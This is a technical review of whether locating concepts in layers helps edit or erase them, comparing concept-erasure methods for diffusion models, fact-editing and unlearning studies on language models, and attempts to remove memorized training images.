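LocoGen's search for cross-attention layers includes this kind of control because it scores every window. In the scores Basu and colleagues plot for Stable Diffusion and SD-XL, some windows change the pictures much more than others, which is direct evidence that layers differ in how much they influence a concept. The missing next step is to edit the windows with weak effects and see whether the edit fails.

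### Most of the cross-attention layers against all of them

In the experiment with PIU, the method for erasing people from a face generator, Cancino Estrada and colleagues trained the whole network, all the cross-attention layers (a common fixed choice), or only the located layers, which are the cross-attention layers in the blocks that best distinguish between people. Unlike in the LocoEdit figure, the results are reported as scores. Each run used the same loss, 300 steps and a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, and the results are averages over ten people. The SRK score combines how well the target is removed and how well everyone else is kept, based on whose average face embedding each generated face is closest to. A higher SRK is better.

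| Weights trained | Similarity to the erased person | Similarity for other people | Face quality for other people | SRK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.760 | 0.734 | – | 0.99 |
| Whole network (900 million) | 0.134 | 0.294 | 0.543 | 51.9 |
| All cross-attention (44 million) | 0.298 | 0.714 | 0.752 | 74.1 |
| Located cross-attention (37 million) | 0.280 | 0.709 | 0.753 | 90.1 |

Training the whole network erased the person but also removed most of the resemblance for everyone else. The learning rate is probably the cause, because at the same rate the whole network can move almost five times as far as the located layers. Training that many weights need not have this effect, since in tests by Li and colleagues, ESD trained 816 million weights to erase parachutes and did little damage to ordinary pictures.

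The comparison with editing all the cross-attention layers is more useful. Editing the located layers preserved other people about equally well and removed the target slightly better. The clear difference was in SRK, which was 16 points higher with the located layers, although similarity to the erased person was only 0.018 lower.

However, SRK is sensitive to small changes in settings. Doubling the weight of the preservation term in the loss raised similarity to the erased person from 0.280 to 0.376 and lowered SRK from 90.1 to 27.2. With the strength of negative guidance set to 1, increasing training from 300 to 400 steps raised SRK from 82.1 to 90.1, half as much as the choice of layers did. With settings chosen for it, the run on all the cross-attention layers might have scored as high as the run on the located layers.

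The two choices also overlap too much for a strong test. Any two sets of 37 million weights out of 44 million share at least 30 million, so even a random set would contain most of the located weights. A more informative test would be to train only the 7 million weights that PIU leaves out and, separately, only 7 million from the located layers. If training the first set failed to remove a face and training the second succeeded, that would be good evidence for the localization.

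With PIU, editing only the located layers works a little better on these ten people and uses slightly less memory than editing all the cross-attention layers. Editing all of them is still a good default, and it needs no analysis of the model.

### Erasers with fixed layers

The most important comparison is between located layers and a good fixed set of layers, because an engineer would otherwise use the fixed set. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons between complete erasure methods, so differences in loss and training can hide or exaggerate the effect of layer choice.

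Li and colleagues' tests of CeFlune include two strong erasers that do not localize the concept. CPE (Concept Pinpoint Eraser) adds small gates that confine the erasure to the target. It affects 32 modules, the same as the number of key and value matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.4. AdvUnlearn changes six modules totaling 7 million weights, the size of one text encoder block. The table gives the share of pictures without the concept, followed by the CLIP score on ordinary captions. The objects column averages results for churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a fish).

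| Method | Layer choice | Objects | Nudity | Van Gogh's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 15.0% / 25.75 | 25.0% / 25.75 | 0.0% / 25.75 |
| CPE | fixed | 99.9% / 25.83 | 82.0% / 25.84 | 13.0% / 25.77 |
| AdvUnlearn | fixed | 96.5% / 25.52 | 83.0% / 23.65 | 92.0% / 25.75 |
| CeFlune | located | 97.0% / 24.05 | 94.0% / 25.83 | 99.0% / 25.40 |

For objects, CPE removed more than CeFlune and did no measurable damage to ordinary pictures, so localization is not necessary to erase an object cleanly. But CPE almost completely failed to remove Van Gogh's style, while CeFlune removed it from nearly every picture. CeFlune was also the best of the three methods at removing nudity.

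AdvUnlearn changes as many modules as CeFlune did for parachutes. It removed objects about as well as CeFlune with less damage, but was somewhat less effective on Van Gogh's style. It was also much slower, and its erasures were easier to undo. Five attacks succeeded against it 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 23.7% for CeFlune.

These results do not show how much CeFlune gains from its choice of modules. Measuring that would require training six other modules of similar size with the same loss. Modules located for a different concept would be a good choice, since concepts from different categories often shared many of the selected modules. If training the modules located for churches also removed parachutes, CeFlune could work without a new search for each concept.

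In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou and colleagues train one of four candidate blocks. Their main ablations vary the loss weight, the strength of the correction and the form of the training data, but keep the selected block, so they don't show whether another block would work better. Training one block takes about 11 minutes, so they could train all four for a given concept in about 45 minutes and compare the results.

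The researchers also tuned the settings for each concept. They multiplied the main feature by −8 for nudity and −5 for parachutes, and the best weight for the preservation term ranged from 0.2 to 2.0. For the competing erasers, they used the official implementations. This is normal when presenting a new method, but some of the new method's advantage may come from tuning rather than from choosing the right block.

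LocoEdit and UCE are more similar, since both use closed-form edits. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, LocoEdit removed more on Infinity, while UCE removed more objects on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. In those two models, UCE always edits the place where the text enters. It may have removed more there because its edit receives a stable input, which a search for important blocks does not account for.

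A related study also supports a fixed choice. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) makes a model forget a single generated picture to find out which training images influenced it. Updating only the key and value matrices worked best of the four sets of weights tested. The goal was to identify training images, so the result may not carry over to concept erasure, but it shows that a small set of weights can work well without a search for each target.

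Zarei and colleagues' experiment on artists would be a good place to test this for erasure. PixArt-α has separate cross-attention layers, so an experimenter could train the key and value matrices in all 28 blocks and compare them with the five located blocks. Zarei and colleagues chose full fine-tuning as their baseline because Kumari and colleagues had reported it was the most effective option for this loss. Full fine-tuning is therefore a sensible baseline for removal, but not for preservation, where the located blocks did better.

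## What language-model experiments show about localization and editing

Researchers have run comparisons on language models that are mostly missing for image models, such as training the weights that localization identifies and then training random weights the same way. These tests are easier on language models because experimenters can measure the probability a model assigns to a fact. For example, they can edit one layer at a time to change how the model completes "Paris is located in", then measure how likely it is to answer "Italy" instead of "France".

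These results apply only partly to concept erasure. Most concern short facts, and the edits replace or suppress an answer instead of removing a style or object from every picture. The architectures also differ, because an edit to one layer of a language model affects everything after it, while the unedited cross-attention layers of a U-Net still receive the concept from the prompt. The experiments can show that a localization score doesn't necessarily indicate where to edit, but they can't show how well a particular score works in Stable Diffusion or FLUX.

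### Tracing and edit success in GPT-J

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether causal tracing predicts where an edit will work. The researchers used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts it completed correctly. The facts came from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true statement with a false answer for testing edits. For each fact, they traced the feed-forward layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and then edited the fact separately at each of nine layers.

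The experiments tested four editing methods. ROME makes a closed-form change to one matrix in one feed-forward layer. Meng and colleagues introduced ROME together with causal tracing and used average tracing results to choose the layer, which is layer 6 in GPT-J. MEMIT spreads a similar change over several layers, five in these experiments. The other two methods use fine-tuning, one on a single layer and the other on five adjacent layers, and both limit how far each weight can move.

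The main measure of success was the *rewrite score*. If $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer, the score is

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5, half of the possible improvement.

Facts with larger tracing effects at a given layer were generally no easier to change there. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and near zero at most other layers. Tracing located many facts outside layers 4–9, where ROME and MEMIT usually edit, yet ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

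Hase and colleagues then used regressions to predict the rewrite score from the choice of layer, the tracing effect, or both. For ROME, the layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together, they explained 94.8%.

The ROME result would be weak evidence by itself. ROME's edits worked at almost every layer, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at the last layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. Fine-tuning a single layer is a better test. In that experiment, the choice of layer explained 75.6% of the variance, and tracing still added only 0.2 percentage points.

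The regressions show that tracing a particular fact gives little information about where to edit it. Average tracing results may still suggest a good layer for all facts, as they did for ROME. Hase and colleagues recommend ignoring the tracing result for the individual fact and always editing an early-to-middle layer. In the terms used for erasers, this is a fixed layer choice.

ROME succeeded at nearly every layer, but Diff-QuickFix worked at only one layer of the CLIP text encoder. One likely reason is that ROME uses gradient steps to search for a layer output that makes the whole model give the new answer. Diff-QuickFix only copies the layer's own output for the replacement prompt, which helps only if the concept depends on that layer.

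### Editing tasks that resemble tracing

Tracing is used to look for a true fact, whereas the edits so far inserted a false one. Hase and colleagues designed four more tasks in case tracing was more useful for a different kind of edit. The table uses their example, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", which the model completes with "Spain". The last column shows how much more variance the tracing effect explained beyond the choice of layer, for whichever of the four editing methods gained most.

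| Task | Goal of the edit | Largest gain from tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original task) | make a false answer, such as "Sweden", more likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | make the model give the answer it gave when noise corrupted the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
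| Fact Forcing | make "Spain" more likely while noise corrupts the subject | 3.2 points |

Fact Erasure is the closest to concept erasure, and tracing was almost useless for it.

Fact Forcing has little practical use, but it is as similar to tracing as an edit can be. Both try to recover the true answer from the same noisy subject, but Fact Forcing changes weights instead of restoring activations. The 3.2-point gain came from fine-tuning five layers, the same number that tracing restored, and was statistically significant. But the choice of layer alone explained 63.4% of the variance, and with ROME the gain was only 0.3 points.

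The researchers attribute the improvement to the noisy input, because the other tasks gave similar results whatever the target answer was and whether the edit raised or lowered its probability. This makes the result less useful for erasure, since a user's prompt for Van Gogh's style contains his name without added noise.

The main finding also held on GPT2-XL, on a second dataset, and when the researchers tested edits on paraphrased prompts. It held for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where one would expect tracing to work best. The researchers also tried localizing facts by setting the outputs of a few layers to zero and measuring how much the answer's probability fell. Like prompt swapping, this tests what happens when layers stop contributing, and its correlation with edit success was again near zero. Zeroing is cruder than a prompt swap, though, so the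 result doesn't directly show that LocoGen would fail.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, so editing one layer can override what the others contribute. They caution that they tested only simple facts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### Successful edits in random places

Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that they found the right location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this on Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. Following earlier work, they trained a small classifier on each head's output to distinguish true from false answers and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. Adding a fixed vector to the outputs of these heads made the model's answers more truthful. The same kind of edit to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, so the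 method seemed to have found the right heads.

They then replaced the fixed vector with an edit trained on pairs of true and false answers:

$$r' = r + \langle a, o \rangle \sum_{h \in H} W_h b_h$$

Here $r$ is the running state after the layer, $o$ contains the outputs of all its heads, and $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ adds to the running state. The values of $a$ and $b_h$ are learned in training, and only the heads in the set $H$ are edited. With this stronger edit, the 16 located heads did about as well as training the output matrices of all the heads, but 16 random heads often did just as well. The researchers also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them matched training all the heads, and none of those five had an accurate classifier.

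The single-head result is a little less extreme than it sounds, because the edit acts through one head but its strength $\langle a, o \rangle$ depends on the outputs of every head in that layer. The study also covers only one behaviour in one model, and its aim was to change the model's answers, not to remove something the model had learned.

Still, it shows that parts chosen by localization can beat random ones under a weak edit and lose that advantage under a stronger one. The same could happen in image models, where fine-tuning might work at text encoder layers on which Diff-QuickFix failed. This also makes it more plausible that training five random blocks of PixArt-α would have removed painters' styles.

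### Forgetting when the location is known

Localization might fail to help simply because the methods find the wrong weights. To rule this out, *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) trained models so that where they stored new knowledge was fixed in advance. *Unlearning* means training a model to forget chosen knowledge, so it is the closest language-model counterpart of concept erasure.

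The researchers first tested existing localization methods on 4,000 questions about invented authors, 10% of which the model had to forget. Each method scored *value vectors*, the rows of the second weight matrix in a feed-forward layer. The researchers trained the top-scoring 10% of these vectors to make the model forget, and compared the results with training a random 10%. Because forgetting more of the target material usually means retaining less of the rest, they measured both throughout training and calculated the area under the resulting curve, where a higher number is better.

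| Vectors trained | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Located by Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| Located by MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| Located by WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random selection did best on both models, although its lead over WAGLE on Llama was within the variation between random draws. MemFlex and WAGLE were also not designed to score value vectors, so the comparison used adapted versions.

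For the controlled test, they first trained a model on the 90% of questions it was supposed to keep. They then trained only a random 10% of its value vectors on the remaining questions, so that only those vectors stored the knowledge to be forgotten. Finally, they made the model forget it by training either the same vectors or an equally large random set elsewhere. The difference between the two choices was not statistically significant in any of the 16 comparisons, which covered four unlearning methods, two models and two measures (every p-value was above 0.3). With one common method on Llama, for example, the area averaged 0.619 for the vectors that stored the knowledge and 0.625 for the random ones.

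This is strong evidence that an eraser can remove knowledge without changing the weights that store it, but weaker evidence about how to choose layers. Lee and colleagues drew both sets at random from the whole model, so nearly every layer would have contained vectors from each. Random vectors could cancel the knowledge within the layer that produced it. The test applies more directly to methods that select single weights, such as CAD and ConceptPrune, than to LocoGen. An equivalent test for layers would confine the knowledge to a few layers and then train other layers.

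Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, also fixed the location in advance, but tested whether the knowledge could come back. They continued training OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with personal data about invented people. The ordinary text updated all the weights, while the personal data updated only preassigned ones, with separate sets for the people the model should forget and those it should remember.

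The researchers could then measure how precisely an unlearning method targets the right weights. They scored each method by the probability that a random weight from the target set shows more sign of unlearning than a random weight from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method, SimNPO, scored only 0.515. OracleGrad, which was set up to change only the correct weights, scored 0.915.

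SimNPO still suppressed the email addresses almost as well as OracleGrad, consistent with the finding that forgetting does not require editing the right weights. The two methods differed more clearly after the researchers trained the unlearned models on other people's personal data and then asked for each forgotten address up to 200 times. MemFlex and AlphaEdit, an editing method descended from ROME, leaked many of the addresses. SimNPO leaked fewer, and OracleGrad leaked the fewest.

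OracleGrad's advantage did not extend to phone numbers and driver's licences, where SimNPO resisted the attack just as well. OracleGrad also uses a different loss from the other methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of weights. Training a random set of weights of the same size with OracleGrad's loss would show how much its resistance depends on location.

### When the choice of layers helped

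Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) make the best case for localization in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, and found that edits based on it often did no better than updating the whole model. But they argue that tracing fails because it picks out components that affect the final answer, which may be the ones that read out a fact and put it into words. An edit that changes only these leaves the fact in the model, and another kind of question can bring it out.

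They instead looked for the layers that first retrieve the fact, a step they call *fact lookup*. Using a dataset of athletes and their sports, they trained a classifier at each layer to predict the sport from the model's activations. Accuracy rose quickly between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They edited the feed-forward layers in these ranges.

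CounterFact has too many different answers for such a classifier, so they first found the components that directly affect the answer, and then the feed-forward layers that pass information to those components.

In one test, they fine-tuned the models to forget which athletes play basketball, changing only the loss-relevant weights that each method selected. The table shows how often the models still gave the correct sport, first with the original wording and then in multiple-choice questions. The last column shows the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

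| Weights trained | Original wording | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching (a faster approximation of tracing) | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Editing the layers chosen by attribution patching appeared to work perfectly on prompts with the original wording, but the models still answered most of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Editing the fact-lookup layers suppressed the answer in both formats. An evaluation limited to ordinary prompts would miss this difference.

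The advantage over training the whole model is much smaller. Both methods scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports. Random components did badly even with the original wording, but Guo and colleagues used learning rates they had tuned for causal tracing, which may not have suited random components.

Editing the fact-lookup layers had a clearer advantage when the researchers edited the models to associate selected athletes with a new sport instead. In multiple-choice questions, models edited in these layers chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models edited with the other main approaches. The researchers then retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the original answers after edits based on causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the fact-lookup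 layers. However, editing random components or the whole model was competitive with editing the fact-lookup layers in this test, so the result is stronger evidence against causal tracing than for localization in general.

The fact-lookup layers were also the same for every athlete. The researchers had to study each model carefully to find these layers, but they did not repeat the search for each athlete. Their success is therefore compatible with Hase and colleagues' advice to use one good choice of layers for all facts.

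A concept-erasure method for diffusion models could adapt the approach by finding the layers where a painter's style first becomes recognisable in the activations. PIU already chooses its layers for faces in a similar way. It is not yet known whether editing such layers makes an erasure harder to undo in a diffusion model.

### Located components can move during training

Localization describes a model before the edit, but fine-tuning then changes the model. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked this change in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They searched for a task's *circuit*, the small set of weight matrices and connections that best reproduces the model's behaviour on that task, and repeated the search as training progressed. The circuits shifted considerably, even for a task the model had already mastered, and attention components shifted more than feed-forward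 ones.

The researchers then trained only the 800 components in the original circuit for arithmetic, while trying to preserve performance on a set of science questions. This worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random components with the same balance of attention and feed-forward matrices. The benefit therefore seemed to come from training fewer weights. With larger circuits, however, training the located components worked better than training random ones.

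Localization helped slightly more when the task was to forget hazardous biological knowledge, which depends mainly on feed-forward layers:

| Components trained | Questions to forget answered wrongly | Other questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| Random | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| Located | 73.6% | 45.7% |

The located components beat random ones by 2 percentage points on forgetting and 1.6 on retention. Chen and colleagues think localization looks more effective in studies of factual knowledge because feed-forward circuits move less during training.

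The researchers also trained the whole model, located the circuit in the trained model, and then trained only those components in the original model. On arithmetic, this worked substantially better than using the original circuit. The method requires a full training run first, so it saves no computation, but the result supports the idea that the original circuit was out of date.

This could be a problem for erasure methods that fine-tune cross-attention layers over hundreds of steps. Scoring the layers again halfway through training would show whether the same ones still matter. Closed-form edits avoid the problem for a single concept because they change the weights in one step, but a sequence of edits could still change which layers matter for later concepts.

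### Damage can depend on shared structure

Choosing the right location may not prevent collateral damage if the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep share structure. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this by training six small language models on Wikipedia. For part of the training, they directed biology articles into a small group of weights and trained the rest of each model to work without that group. The longer they did this, the more the models separated biology from other subjects.

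They then made each model forget biology, using three unlearning methods that did not use any information about how the models were trained. At the same level of forgetting, the ordinary model lost about four times as much of its other knowledge as the models with the clearest separation under two methods, and 1.3 times as much under the third. The special training may have changed other things besides the separation between subjects, but the data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models.

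If painters' styles share structure in the same way, an erasure method may be unable to remove one style without harming another, even if it finds every relevant layer.

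## Memorized training images: a case where localization misled

Researchers have also located single training images inside diffusion models, removed them and later checked whether the removal had worked. Some captions make a model reproduce the training image they were paired with, whatever noise it starts from, which is called *memorization*. It mostly affects images that appear many times in the training data, and it can expose private or copyrighted pictures.

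Most studies use the same 500 captions for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of these, 112 produce a nearly perfect copy of a training image (*verbatim* memorization). The other 388 reproduce only part of the image, such as an object or the background (*template* memorization). Researchers detect copies with SSCD, a network that compares images, and usually count a similarity above 0.7 as a copy.

### NeMo and subspace pruning

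*Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) searched for the neurons responsible for memorization in the value layers of cross-attention. To detect memorization quickly, the researchers used the first denoising step. The difference between the model's prediction and the starting noise stays similar across starting noises when a caption is memorized, and varies more when it isn't. They measured this consistency and set the threshold using 50,000 ordinary captions.

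The method, NeMo, then gives each neuron a z-score comparing its activation for the memorized caption with its activations for ordinary captions. It switches off every neuron with a score above 5 or below −5, and widens the selection until the consistency falls below the cut-off. It then switches the neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and keeps in the selection only those that restore the copying when switched on.

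This left a median of four neurons for verbatim captions, and a single neuron was enough for 28 captions. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. Image quality on ordinary captions hardly changed. NeMo therefore passed a random control, which most tests of located layers in image models lack.

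Hintersdorf and colleagues did caution that they thought these neurons trigger the copying while other parts of the U-Net, such as the convolutional layers, carry it out.

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace*, looked at the feed-forward layers instead. They scored and removed weights much as ConceptPrune does, but compared a set of memorized captions with an empty prompt and considered only the top 1% of each row.

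Ten different sets of ten captions led to very similar selections of weights, and removing those found with one set also reduced copying for captions outside it. Chavhan and colleagues concluded that memorization occupies a small subspace of the model, shared by many images. They also fine-tuned a model on data in which 100 images each appeared 50 times. An extraction attack, which generates many pictures per caption and looks for near-identical ones, recovered eight of the 100 images before pruning and none afterwards.

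The selections may also overlap because some of the selected weights respond to any detailed caption, memorized or not. Comparing against an empty prompt would not rule these weights out. Repeating the selection with sets of ordinary captions would show how much of the overlap is specific to memorization.

### The images were still in the model

All five researchers behind NeMo later helped show that it had not removed the images. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) searched for other text embeddings that would make a pruned model produce a given training image. These embeddings need not match any words. The search requires the model's weights and a copy of the image, so it is more a test of removal than a realistic attack.

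A long enough search can make the model produce almost any picture, including ones it never memorized, so the researchers limited the search's length. Within that limit, the model reproduced at most 2% of non-memorized images. Most non-memorized images needed a search about ten times as long.

An image counted as still memorized if at least one of ten generated pictures was a copy. After NeMo, the original captions still produced copies of 20% of the images, and the search recovered copies of 99%. After subspace pruning, the original captions produced no copies, but the search recovered copies of 72%. The results were similar for 32 memorized images in Stable Diffusion 2.0, where the search recovered all of them after NeMo and 53% after subspace pruning.

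Stronger pruning either failed to prevent recovery or made image quality worse. The researchers applied NeMo five times, each time to the embeddings that had just brought the images back, and the next search still recovered 99% of the images. In some cases NeMo no longer found any neurons to remove, even though the model could still produce the image. Raising subspace pruning from 1% to 10% of the weights reduced recovery to 1%, but FID rose from 16.9 to 37.3, compared with 14.4 for the unedited model.

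Part of the failure is visible without any search. In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared the foreground and background of each generated picture separately with the training images. Most of the methods they tested eliminated over 90% of verbatim copies, but copied foregrounds persisted, which a measure that compares whole pictures can miss.

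### Many inputs for one image

Kowalczuk and colleagues then tested whether a memorized image has a location at all. For one image, they started the search from 100 random points in the embedding space. All 100 searches succeeded, and the resulting embeddings were further apart than the starting points. Starting from the embeddings of 100 unrelated captions gave the same result. The caption that NeMo had blocked was therefore only one of many inputs that produce the image.

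Next, they compared the activations these embeddings cause in the first denoising step, using the same starting noise each time. In the layers that NeMo and subspace pruning edit, activations for 100 embeddings of one image differed about as much as those for 100 captions of different images, though slightly less in the feed-forward layers.

This is less surprising than it sounds for NeMo's layers, because a value layer multiplies the embedding by a fixed matrix, so embeddings that are far apart will usually give activations that are far apart. The distance between activations also counts every difference equally, whether or not it affects the image. For example, the lists (10, 3, −4) and (10, −5, 2) are far apart, but they have the same effect if only the first number matters for the image.

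In the other layers, activations for one image also varied a lot. But in layers that work directly on the image, activations for different images varied considerably more, especially deeper in the network. This is expected if many inputs take different routes through cross-attention and then converge on the same image.

### Agreement between selections as a test

If a method has found the weights that store an image, it should select roughly the same weights whichever input produces that image. Kowalczuk and colleagues measured this as the number of weights in both selections divided by the number in either:

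$$\text{agreement}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one embedding leads to neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another to neurons 1, 2, 3 and 5, the two sets share three of five distinct neurons, so their agreement is 0.6.

For subspace pruning, the agreement between embeddings of the same image was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first value layer and above 0.8 in the others. But a layer counts as full agreement if the method selects nothing there for either input, and NeMo selected nothing in three of the seven layers it searched.

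An agreement of 0.6 is far above the value of about 0.005 expected for two random selections of 1% of the weights. More importantly, selections for *different* memorized images agreed about as well as selections for the same image, so what the methods consistently find is not specific to the image.

This fits the overlap that Chavhan and colleagues reported, although the two papers interpret it differently. Chavhan and colleagues thought the weights shared between images store the memorized content. But if those weights stored the images, removing them should have stopped the search from recovering the images.

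Kowalczuk and colleagues also say that the two methods find inconsistent weights for the same image. This is weaker evidence, because NeMo searches value layers and subspace pruning searches feed-forward layers, so they could not have selected the same weights. The comparison covers only how the selections are spread over the layers. NeMo mostly selected weights in the first layer it searched, while subspace pruning selected weights at every depth.

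A useful agreement test must compare methods or inputs on the same layers and use the agreement between different targets as a baseline. Without that baseline, CeFlune's selections for a single concept would look reliable, even though its selections for concepts from different categories could overlap almost as much.

### Is memorization "not local"?

The wording of the main claim has changed. *Finding Dori* first appeared in July 2025 with a title that called memorization "Less Local Than Assumed". In October, Kowalczuk and colleagues changed this to "Is Not Local". The title of the 2026 conference version no longer mentions locality, but its abstract still says that memorization is not inherently local.

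The first wording fits the evidence best. The experiments show that no small set of weights found by these methods is needed for every input that produces an image. They don't rule out that the image is stored in a limited part of the network that many inputs can reach. Kowalczuk and colleagues acknowledge that the self-attention or convolutional layers, where they did not compare selected weights, could show signs of locality. Hintersdorf and colleagues found that switching off convolutional neurons did not stop the copying, but they used the original captions and tested only one way of selecting neurons.

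### Fine-tuning without a location

As an alternative, Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned the whole U-Net. They repeatedly searched for embeddings that made the model reproduce a memorized image, then trained it to generate *surrogates* from them, which are images with similar content that are not copies. They made the surrogates with NeMo, which can still suppress a copy temporarily. The loss resembles Concept Ablation's, with the recovered embedding in place of the prompt to erase. Training on ordinary captioned images at the same time preserved the model's general quality.

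The table compares this with three other methods that fine-tune the model without first locating the image: two concept erasers and SISS, which targets particular training images.

| Method | Images copied from the original captions | Images copied after the search |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11% | 98% |
| Concept Ablation | 29% | 97% |
| SISS | – | 39% |
| Fine-tuning on recovered embeddings | 0% | 2% |

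Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute their success to no longer assuming that memorization has a location, but the variety of inputs used in training is a more likely reason. ESD and Concept Ablation don't search for a location either, and they did as badly as NeMo. Both train on the original caption or variations of it, so other inputs can still produce the image. The researchers themselves suggest this explanation for why the two methods failed.

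They also tried fine-tuning with LoRA, which did not fully remove the images even after 50 passes over them. They see this as further evidence that removal requires changes to the whole model. However, they added LoRA to all the fully connected layers, and in one version to the convolutional layers too. LoRA restricts how each layer can change, so its failure is weak evidence about which layers need to change. Training only a few layers on the same recovered embeddings would be a better test, especially with random layers as a control.

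The method requires a moderate amount of compute. On one A100 GPU, it takes about 20 seconds per image, plus 10 seconds per image for each pass. For 112 images and five passes, this comes to 2.2 hours, which the researchers round up to 2.5. Pruning requires less compute and no training.

FID improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6, but the fine-tuned model's images scored lower than the unedited model's, and slightly lower than NeMo's, on automatic metrics based on human preferences. One more round of training on 80,000 ordinary images closed most of this gap, and the share of images the search could recover stayed at 3%.

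The removal is also less complete than it seems from the 2%. When the researchers doubled the length of the search and started from random embeddings, they recovered 29% of the memorized images. A search of that length reproduced only 8% of ordinary images, so some trace of the memorized ones probably remained. Using longer searches during training lowered the 29% to 5%.

Another approach leaves the weights unchanged and steers each generation away from the memorized image. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) proposes such a method and criticizes fine-tuning as inefficient and often not robust. Steering makes sense for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who has downloaded an open model can switch the steering off.

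### From one image to a style or a face

A memorized image is an unusually narrow target. Kowalczuk and colleagues stress that removing one picture of a car should leave the model able to draw cars, whereas a concept eraser should stop it from drawing any car. So the poor results for ESD and Concept Ablation in the table don't show that these methods fail at their intended task.

The boundary between an image and a concept is not sharp, though. Hintersdorf and colleagues found two neurons, one linked to pictures of people and the other to podcast covers, that together accounted for 17% of the verbatim captions. Di and colleagues generated 20 pictures per caption and found that a single caption could produce copies of up to 17 training images, often of related things such as carpets from one manufacturer. When they grouped similar captions and switched off all the neurons NeMo had found for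 a group, copying fell somewhat more than when they treated each caption separately.

The problem of testing only one input also applies to concept erasure. Weights selected with "a house in the style of Van Gogh" may matter for his name but not for every way of requesting his style, such as the prompt "Starry night painting", which still worked after Diff-QuickFix. A random control doesn't detect this, because the selected weights do matter for the prompts used to select them.

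The results about neurons and single weights may not apply to whole layers. If a few cross-attention layers control a style, withholding the concept from those layers might prevent the style for unusual inputs as well as for the painter's name. Repeating a prompt swap with embeddings found by a search would test this directly.

Such a search is harder to interpret for a style than for a memorized image. Many different pictures count as a Van Gogh, so a search may find one even in a model that has lost most of what it learned about his work. A fair test would compare the result with an equally long search for a painter whose work the model never saw. Faces are closer to memorized images because the result has to match one particular person, and people who were not in the training data could serve as the control.

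Whether pruning prevents recovery also depends on the kind of search. UnlearnDiff, which often restores erased concepts by changing the words of a prompt, recovered no memorized images after either kind of pruning. Pruning may therefore be enough for a service that accepts only written prompts, but an open model also has to withstand searches over embeddings.

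## Why the layer that matters may not be the layer to edit

The case for editing located layers rests on three premises:

1. The localization procedure finds the layers that carry the concept.
2. Changing the weights in those layers removes the concept.
3. Changing weights there harms other concepts less than changing weights elsewhere.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Hase and colleagues point out that successfully editing the located component doesn't show whether edits work better where the localization score is higher, whether the same change could have been made elsewhere, or whether it would have been cleaner there.

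### Do located layers carry the concept?

The two main localization procedures seem to give contradictory results on the first generation of Stable Diffusion. Basu and colleagues used causal tracing on version 1.4 and found that restoring a cross-attention layer mostly failed to bring a concept back. A year later, Basu and colleagues used prompt swapping on version 1.5 and found that two adjacent cross-attention layers, starting at layer 8, control style.

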